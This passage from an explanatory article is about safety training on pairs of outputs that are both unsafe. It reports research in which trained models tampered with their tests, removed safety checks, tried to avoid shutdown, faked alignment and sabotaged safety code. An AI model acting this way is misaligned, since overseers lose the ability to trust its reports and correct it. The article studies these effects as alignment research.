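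The safe responses may not explain all of the improvement. Adding them to a basic version of the method raised the share of safe outputs during training from 24% to 50%, but a version with two other changes and no safe responses also reached 50%. One of those changes made the reward on harmful prompts depend only on safety, instead of also on usefulness and honesty. However, supervised training on the same safe responses, without reinforcement learning, reached an error of 4.5% on this model, far below GRPO's, though it did worse than GRPO on two other models.

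A developer can also repair the group itself. In *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), a method for models that handle images and text, an unsafe output counts towards the update only after the model has reflected on it and written a corrected answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) discusses a simpler approach, filtering out unanimous groups and sampling new prompts. It reports that the model began to learn under GRPO only after the researchers enlarged the set of training prompts, possibly because more groups then contained a contrast, though they did not count these groups. Replacing the prompts keeps training efficient but removes those on which the model always fails, as discarding both-unsafe pairs does.

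### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The examples so far have covered single updates. Over many updates, training moves the model toward a target policy. As in the theory behind SafeDPO, this policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where β is the weight on staying near the reference model, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a safe output has a reward of 0 and an unsafe one has −v − K, where K is the fixed charge. The odds between the two unsafe outputs become:

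π\*(B)/π\*(A) = π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) × e^((v(A) − v(B))/β)

The odds of producing any unsafe output against any safe one become:

π\*(unsafe)/π\*(safe) = e^(−K/β) × [sum of π_ref(y) × e^(−v(y)/β) over the unsafe outputs] / π_ref(safe)

The charge appears only in the second formula, where it scales the total unsafe share. The order between A and B determines how that share is split between them. The violation scores affect both the total and the split.

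Suppose the starting model gives the full guide (A) 89% of the time, the vague tip (B) 10% and the refusal (S) 1%. The table shows the best policy as β falls. A gets the remaining probability.

| β | B, no charge | S, no charge | B, charge of 10 | S, charge of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 19% | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 11% | 2% | 95% |
| 1 | 53% | 39% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
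| 0.5 | 15% | 84% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Without a charge, the vague tip becomes more than five times as common before it declines. At β = 0.5 it is still more common than at the start, even though 84% of outputs are refusals. With a charge, its share rises only to about 16% and then falls sharply.

The table can also be read as a timeline. In an idealised version of training, each step multiplies every output's probability by e^(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities. After t steps, the policy is the same as the optimum at β = 1/(ηt), so lower rows correspond to longer training. The model passes through a stage of producing the mild violation before it reaches the safe output, and a developer who stops training too early releases it at that stage.

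At β = 0.1, a common setting, the optimum is safe with or without the charge. A gap of 2 points divides B's odds relative to the refusal by e^20, or nearly 500 million. A mild violation can remain likely in the optimum at that setting only if it is very mild or gains from helpfulness. A violation of 0.1 would divide the odds by only 2.7. If the reward is h − 1.5v, B scores 2 and the refusal scores 1, so lowering β makes B more dominant. Longer training then makes the problem worse. A charge of 10 lowers B's score to −8 and restores the safe optimum.

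All of this assumes that training can reach a safe output. If S has no probability in practice, A and B divide the whole distribution and the charge does nothing. Chen and colleagues worked out the optimum for this case when every unsafe output has the same reward. Their objective also includes an entropy bonus, a reward for variety that some developers add to encourage exploration. With λ_KL as the weight on staying near the reference model and λ_H as the weight on variety, the best policy is:

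π\*(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Since α is below 1, training flattens the distribution. If the two weights are equal and the model starts with one unsafe output at 80% and another at 20%, training moves them to 67% and 33%. The rarer output becomes more likely whether it is the milder or the more severe one. In the team's experiments on hard prompts, the rate of unsafe outputs stayed high while the outputs became more varied in meaning, which fits the theory.

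If graded scores replace equal ones, the same calculation multiplies each output's share by e^(−v/(λ_KL + λ_H)). This can stop the more severe outputs from spreading, which is one of the better arguments for ranking unsafe outputs. The model would still be unsafe on that prompt, but less so.

### How DPO can lower both outputs

DPO compares two outputs rather than an output with a group, and its loss depends only on how much the preferred output's probability has risen relative to the other's since training began. Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer B to A, and A's probability falls from 89% to 8.9% while B's falls from 10% to 5%. B's probability relative to A's has risen fivefold, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62 with β at 0.1. Outputs outside the pair now have the other 86% of the probability. The loss is the same whether those outputs are refusals or a third, more harmful guide.

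*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, in which the preferred outputs become less probable even as the loss improves. This can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good outputs, but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to outputs that are much worse or opposite in meaning.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over the runs, and "Yes" became much more probable. The model represents "No" and "Never" with similar vectors because their meanings are similar. Lowering the probability of "Never" therefore also lowers that of "No", and the difference between the two vectors can point towards a word that was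 not used in training.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how much probability the preferred output will lose. As a model reads an answer, it represents the text so far as a vector at each step. If H(B) and H(A) are the sums of those vectors for the preferred and rejected answers, the score is:

H(B) · H(A) − H(B) · H(B)

The dot product is large when the two sums point the same way. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, or that the rejected answer is longer and so contributes more vectors. Both seem likely when both answers are unsafe. Two answers to the same shoplifter share much of their content, and the fuller answer, which is the rejected one, is usually longer.

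The team then used DPO to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model answered every prompt twice. A refusal was preferred to an answer that complied, and if both answers were of the same kind, a general reward model chose between them. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training had the opposite of the intended effect:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change in log-probability of the preferred answers |
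|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

A fall of 48 in log-probability means that a typical preferred answer became about 10^21 times less probable. This is the change for the whole answer, so the drop for each word is much smaller.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs in which both answers complied with the harmful request, and refusal rates fell about as much as they had on the full dataset. This is the closest published experiment to training only on pairs of unsafe answers. However, the reward model had ranked the answers by general quality, not by harm, so it may often have preferred the more useful and more dangerous one. Choosing the preferred answer at random in the full dataset produced similar results, which suggests that the direction of these preferences mattered less than the similarity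 of the answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the milder answer always preferred.

Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates further, even though the preferred answers still lost probability (−45.7 and −27.7). Displacement therefore isn't always harmful. With the filtered data, the probability lost by the preferred refusals apparently went to other refusals.

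*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows why DPO does so little to raise the preferred output. Each update pushes the preferred output up and the rejected one down with the same weight, which shrinks as the gap between them grows. The weight is 50% at the start, 12% once the preferred output leads by two points on DPO's own score, and 0.7% once it leads by five. The model can open that gap just by making the rejected output very improbable, and after that DPO does almost nothing to raise the preferred one.

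Zhao and colleagues use one loss term to raise the probability of a safe answer, with a weight that never shrinks, and a separate term to lower the probability of a harmful answer compared with the reference model. If both answers in a pair were unsafe, this method would lower the probability of both, and the safe answer would have to come from elsewhere.

Displacement also occurs in training without both-unsafe pairs. In 2026, Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked the probability of the preferred answers while they trained Gemma-2 on safety data. It fell markedly under DPO and under SafeDPO, which discards both-unsafe pairs. Their method, Suan, largely avoided the fall. Discarding both-unsafe pairs may remove some of the most similar outputs from the data, but it doesn't make DPO raise the probability of the safe ones.

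A growing gap between the preferred and rejected outputs is therefore weak evidence that a model is becoming safer. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a safety dataset in half by how unevenly the model understood the two answers in each pair. Training on the more uneven half produced larger gaps but less safe models.

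### When training moves past the mild violation

Whether ranking eventually leads to safe outputs depends largely on what the policy still produces after the severe violations are gone. The table shows how GRPO treats four possible groups of eight outputs when the reward is −v, with no fixed penalty.

| Group | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A, four B | −1.00 | +1.00 | None sampled |
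| Four A, three B, one S | −0.96 | +0.75 | +1.61 |
| Seven B, one S | None sampled | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Eight B | None sampled | 0 | None sampled |

While full guides are common, training reinforces the vague tip. Once the guides are gone, the same rule penalizes the tip, as long as the model still sometimes refuses. A single refusal among seven tips then gets the largest advantage in the table. In this case, ranking moves the model from severe violations to mild ones, and then to safe outputs, because each is better than the last.

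If no refusal appears, training gets no further than the last row. All eight outputs have the same violation, so there is nothing left to compare. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model still has an effect, pulling the model back towards the full guides. The model settles near the mild violation, and a fixed deduction can't move it, because it applies to every output in the group.

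The chance of escaping depends on how often the policy produces a safe output. Ranking A against B doesn't directly make safe outputs more frequent, but it may help indirectly. The vague tip ends with a warning against theft, and reinforcing that warning could make a full refusal more likely. But GRPO usually gives every word in an output the same advantage, as Feng and colleagues note, so it reinforces the tip as strongly as the warning. Ranking is more likely to help when the milder output is an unfinished version of a safe one, such as an agent's attempt that lacks only a request for permission, than when it is a shorter version of the harmful one.

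Labelling errors can also leave the model producing mild violations instead of refusing. Suppose a group contains two full guides, five vague tips and one refusal, and the classifier wrongly labels the tips as safe. With a safe-or-unsafe reward, the tips and the refusal each get +0.58, so the five tips together get most of the upward push. *TRUER* (2026) describes the same mechanism in training on maths problems, where the most common answer is rewarded. If 18 of 32 answers share one mistake and 10 are right, each update favours the mistake, and the right answer becomes harder to recover. The risk is greater for mild violations, which Ji and colleagues' severity classifier missed most often.

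A developer who looks only at the average violation could easily miss that training has settled on the milder violation. If every output to a prompt changes from the full guide to the vague tip, the average falls from 6 to 2, which would look like steady progress on a graph, but the share of groups with no safe output stays at 100%. Chen and colleagues tracked that share during training, and a developer could use it to identify which prompts need a safe answer from outside the policy.

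## Does learning a mild violation lead to worse conduct?

A model that learns to give vague shoplifting tips has a limited fault. It would be more worrying if the same training also made the model more likely to lie, help with serious crimes or undermine the people overseeing it, even though nobody trained it to do these things.

In human organisations, small breaches can lead to large ones through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She introduced the term in a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. The design did not allow for this damage, but those shuttles had returned safely, so people at NASA came to treat some of it as normal. Each flight then set the standard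 for the next, much as GRPO's baseline falls when every output in a group is bad. However, the engineers tolerated more and more of the same fault, whereas training a language model on one fault can produce faults of a different kind.

### Bad code and bad advice

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad output can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming. Its answers included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

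Models trained on secure code stayed aligned. So did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, at least on the same questions. Insecure code alone therefore does not explain the change. The change seems to depend on what an answer implies about the assistant, since an assistant that writes insecure code may be deceiving a user or helping a teacher.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on each set of 6,000 wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the matching correct answers did not. After training on wrong car advice, one model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

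The team also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. The model was only scored on its own answers and had no bad examples to copy. The effect therefore doesn't require imitation, which matters for any method that gives an unsafe output a positive reward.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. They found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the models trained on bad answers less misaligned. In their account, a model can easily fit the bad answers by adopting such a character, but it then picks up the character's other bad habits too.

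The broader effect was easy to reverse. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the model's answers to the team's test questions were misaligned.

### Which kinds of conduct get worse

A single misalignment rate doesn't show whether a model's new behaviour is worse than the behaviour it was trained on. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight open models. They trained each model on 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data.

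Their measure divides the rise in a behaviour's rate by the largest rise possible. If 50% of a model's answers were deceptive before training and 70% were after, the shift is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. The table averages their results over the eight models.

| Behaviour | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 |
| Hallucination | 0.27 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.23 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 |
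| Dangerous content | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy | 0.14 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.05 |

Training on narrow faults led to other faults, but it had little effect on help with weapons of mass destruction, perhaps the gravest behaviour on the list. Deception rose most, although it was already common, with starting rates between 46% and 70%. The shift measure makes a rise from a high rate look larger than the same rise from near zero.

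The average shift also differed greatly between models: it was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest. The smaller shift may not mean that Qwen3.8-27B is safer, because Domingues and colleagues trained small add-on adapters instead of the whole model, and Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design put much of it out of the adapters' reach.

### Cheating where little is at stake

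Insecure code and wrong medical advice can do real damage, so they are not very good examples of a mild violation. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied a milder violation, reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task well. They wrote over a thousand examples on short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained several models to imitate them.

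After training, the models exploited scoring flaws in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Training on low-stakes cheating can therefore lead to more serious misconduct. However, these models were trained to imitate the cheating, and none of their training examples ranked it below another output.

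Wang and colleagues found that cheating learned through reinforcement learning led to a narrower range of other misconduct. A model from the o3-mini family learned to tamper with the tests that checked its code, and by the end of training it did so on about 80% of tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to their main set of questions. But it gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, and removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal, more often than a model trained under a stricter grader.

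In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat and at about the same time became misaligned in other ways. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the team had it work on their own safety research code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

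Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A developer who trained on pairs of unsafe outputs and tested only chat answers could miss the same problem.

### When the prompt permits the hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues also told the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment in other areas fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

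This suggests that the spread depends more on whether the model treats the conduct as forbidden than on the conduct itself. If so, pairs in which both responses are unsafe are the worrying kind of data. A chat model has usually already learned that it should not help a shoplifter, so rewarding the vague tip (B) rewards it for breaking that rule.

Permitting the violation in the training prompt may hide part of the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such "inoculation prompts" in supervised training on three datasets. The trained models behaved well on standard questions, but repeating the training prompt made them misaligned again. So did harmless prompts of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training answers came from the model itself, which is closer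 to reinforcement learning.

Mixing good examples in with bad ones had a similar weakness. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With a system prompt containing instructions to format answers as Python code, 22.3% were. Developers always mix both-unsafe pairs with other data, so a model that does well on a standard test could still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble those pairs.

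### Does milder training data spread less?

The evidence so far is indirect on whether training on mild violations leads to less misconduct in other situations than training on severe ones. If it does, ranking pairs in which both responses are unsafe would be safer than the experiments on insecure code suggest.

Wang and colleagues wrote two sets of wrong answers for each subject. The obviously wrong ones were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, and the subtly wrong ones were more plausible. Training on the subtle set produced slightly more misalignment on average. However, the grading counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and the models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice also isn't always a milder violation, since a patient is more likely to follow a wrong dose that looks right.

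In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying severity. They trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then scored each example for harmfulness with WildGuard, a safety classifier, removed a fifth of the data at a time, and retrained.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
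|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| The fifth that WildGuard scored most harmful | Little change |
| The fifth that WildGuard scored least harmful | About 47% |
| The fifth with the most estimated influence on misalignment | About 40% |
| The fifth with the least estimated influence | Almost 55% |

The influence estimates measure how closely an example's training signal matches the signal that would make the model's test answers more misaligned. They predicted the effect of removing data better than harmfulness did.

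Harmfulness had a clearer effect when Paulo and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on the more harmful tenths became more misaligned. But a model trained only on examples with little influence still became misaligned. A developer could therefore reduce the spread of misalignment by avoiding the worst examples, but training on mild ones might still cause it.

WildGuard's scores, like those of Dai and colleagues' cost model, reflect confidence more than degree of harm. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that WildGuard was not designed to grade examples that are all harmful. When a dataset came in several levels of severity, Domingues and colleagues used only the most overt level, so their results don't show how the levels compare.

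The subject of the training data may matter as much as its severity. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared how models represented the test questions and the training data before training. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73. They argue against the idea that the model adopts an evil character.

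A test by Dubiński and colleagues fits this account. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, but none were when the user was bored on a road trip. By analogy, rewarding the vague shoplifting tip might first affect answers about other petty theft, and affect answers about bomb-making later or not at all.

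The amount of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early could limit broad misalignment. With both-unsafe pairs, though, stopping early could leave the policy producing mild violations, because it often passes through these before it reaches safe outputs.

### Learning from the difference between two weak outputs

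Preference training can have the opposite effect from imitation, even with the same outputs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 on eight standard tests, on pairs of answers from weaker models. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its average to 56.1. Using DPO instead, to make it prefer the better answer to the worse one, raised its average from 63.9 to 64.5.

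Their explanation is that preference training teaches the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and the model can continue in that direction beyond both. In a simple experiment demonstrating this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer, on answers with two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
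| Imitate answers with three | 4.4 |
| Prefer three to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three to another with three | 6.1 |

In the shoplifting example, this could make the model safer, since training it to prefer B to the full guide (A) could move it past B towards a refusal. The choice of label would also matter more, because if annotators preferred A for its helpfulness, the model could move past A and become more harmful than either output in the pair.

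The model also extrapolates from every consistent difference within the pairs, not just the severity of the violation. B is shorter and vaguer than A, so the model might learn to be brief or vague on harmless questions too. In the headings experiment, the model turned almost every word into a heading.

Delta learning also worked on a larger scale. Geng and colleagues took Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 tests, and trained it to prefer answers from a model that averaged 57.5 to answers from one that averaged 45.8. Its average rose to 63.4. Training it instead on its developers' preference data, which relied on much stronger models, raised the average to 63.0.

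A proof for a much simpler model may explain why this works. A student learns to sort examples into two classes by moving towards the labels of one teacher and away from the labels of a worse one. Where the teachers give the same label, right or wrong, the two pushes cancel. The student therefore learns only from examples where the teachers disagree, and the better teacher is right more often on those. If the student starts out right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve the student when there are more than 2,000 input features.

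For A and B, the help they share would likewise cancel, leaving only the difference in severity. But the cancellation is exact only in the simple model. The proof also draws the teachers at random, so their errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, whereas both-unsafe pairs often come from the policy itself and may share its errors.

Even in ordinary preference training, a difference in quality between the two answers did not always help. Tülu's performance fell when the better answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the worse ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. DPO had lowered the probability of both answers, though both were much better than what Tülu could write. It can also lower both probabilities when the pair consists of two similar unsafe outputs.

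### Delta learning and jailbreaks

Geng and colleagues tested their Tülu models on six safety benchmarks, three for refusing unsafe requests and three for resisting jailbreaks. The average score across all six fell from 93.2 to between 85.5 and 92.6, depending on which models had written the answers. Refusal scores hardly changed, so almost all of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks.

| Preferred and rejected answers | Resistance of the preferred model | Resistance of the rejected model | Tülu after training |
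|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |

Tülu's resistance to jailbreaks fell most when the preferred answers came from the model that was easier to jailbreak. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu learned this difference too, which would fit their hypothesis. The other two rows do not fit it, because Tülu's resistance fell even though the preferred model resisted jailbreaks better than the rejected one.

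Geng and colleagues suspect that the training prompts rarely brought out differences in safety. The original Tülu preference data, which used much the same prompts, also lowered resistance, to 79.1. In any case, Geng and colleagues ranked the responses in each pair by the size of the model that wrote them, not by harm. They say that how to choose prompts and differences that improve safety is an open question.

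### Two predictions for the same pair

Research on emergent misalignment and research on delta learning suggest opposite outcomes when a model is trained on a pair of outputs that are both unsafe. If the model learns from the content of the preferred output, it learns to help a thief and may become worse in other ways. Learning from the difference between the two outputs would instead teach it to be less harmful, and it may also improve in other ways.

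Most of the evidence for emergent misalignment comes from training that favoured bad outputs over good ones or offered no comparison. Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate bad answers, as did Taylor and colleagues. Wang and colleagues rewarded inaccurate answers over accurate ones, and Anthropic's model earned reward by cheating. When both outputs in a pair are unsafe and ranked by harm, training instead favours the less harmful one.

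Which prediction is right could depend on the training method. DPO compares the two outputs directly and can lower the probability of both, which makes it more like delta learning. GRPO is more like the experiments that rewarded bad answers, because it can give a mild violation a positive advantage when the rest of the group is worse.

Some evidence supports the more hopeful prediction. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained models on pairs of wrong answers, one less wrong than the other. The models then made smaller errors and sometimes gave fully correct answers. But the training answers were wrong rather than unsafe, and a factual mistake is weaker evidence of bad character. In safety training, Kim and colleagues made their model much safer with DPO on harmlessness preferences, even though the data included pairs in which both answers were unsafe. They tested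 for harmful requests and over-refusal, but not for the wider conduct that emergent misalignment affects.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to prefer the milder of two unsafe outputs and then tested it for other, more serious kinds of misconduct. A team could easily run one using pairs of answers about petty theft. They would train one copy of a model to prefer the milder answer in each pair, a second to imitate that answer, and a third on the same pairs with the preferred answer chosen at random. They would then test all three for deception, sabotage and help with serious crimes, using both ordinary questions and questions that resemble the training prompts. If only the second copy became worse, the danger would come from imitating the milder answer rather than from learning to prefer it.

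### Does ranking two wrongs condone one of them?

Apart from what a model learns, some people may object that choosing the better of two unsafe outputs approves of it. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In 1984, James Forrester published what is now known as the gentle murder paradox:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder Jones gently.
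3. Smith does murder Jones.

The second and third statements seem to imply that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering someone gently necessarily involves murdering them. Standard deontic logic has a rule that if a person ought to do one thing, and doing it necessarily involves another, they ought to do the other too. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first statement.

One reply is that the obligation in the second statement applies only to how the act is done. If there is a murder, it ought to be gentle, but it does not follow that there ought to be a gentle murder. Another reply rejects the rule that an obligation to murder gently implies an obligation to murder.

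A third reply is to define obligation by a ranking of outcomes. The best outcome is that Smith murders nobody, a gentle murder is worse, and a brutal one is worse still. "If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently" means only that the best outcomes in which he murders Jones are those in which he does it gently. An act is permitted only if it is part of one of the best outcomes overall, so even a gentle murder is not permitted.

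By the same reasoning, preferring B to A does not condone B as long as the reward model scores a refusal above both.

The paradox also shows where training can go wrong. Smith is obliged to be gentle only if he is going to murder Jones anyway. When a GRPO group contains only A and B, training drops that condition. The user's question doesn't include the words "if you are going to help a thief anyway", so the model learns to give B. The condition was also never true of the model as it is of Smith, since the model could have refused.

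Criminal law avoids this problem. Theft carries a shorter sentence than armed robbery, but it is still punished. The equivalent in training is to lower the probability of both outputs, and to lower A's more.

A developer could also state in the training prompt that both answers are unacceptable and ask which is less harmful. This would resemble inoculation prompting, except that it would forbid the conduct instead of permitting it. Nobody seems to have tested it on pairs where both answers are unsafe. The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a later prompt with similar wording could trigger the mild violation.
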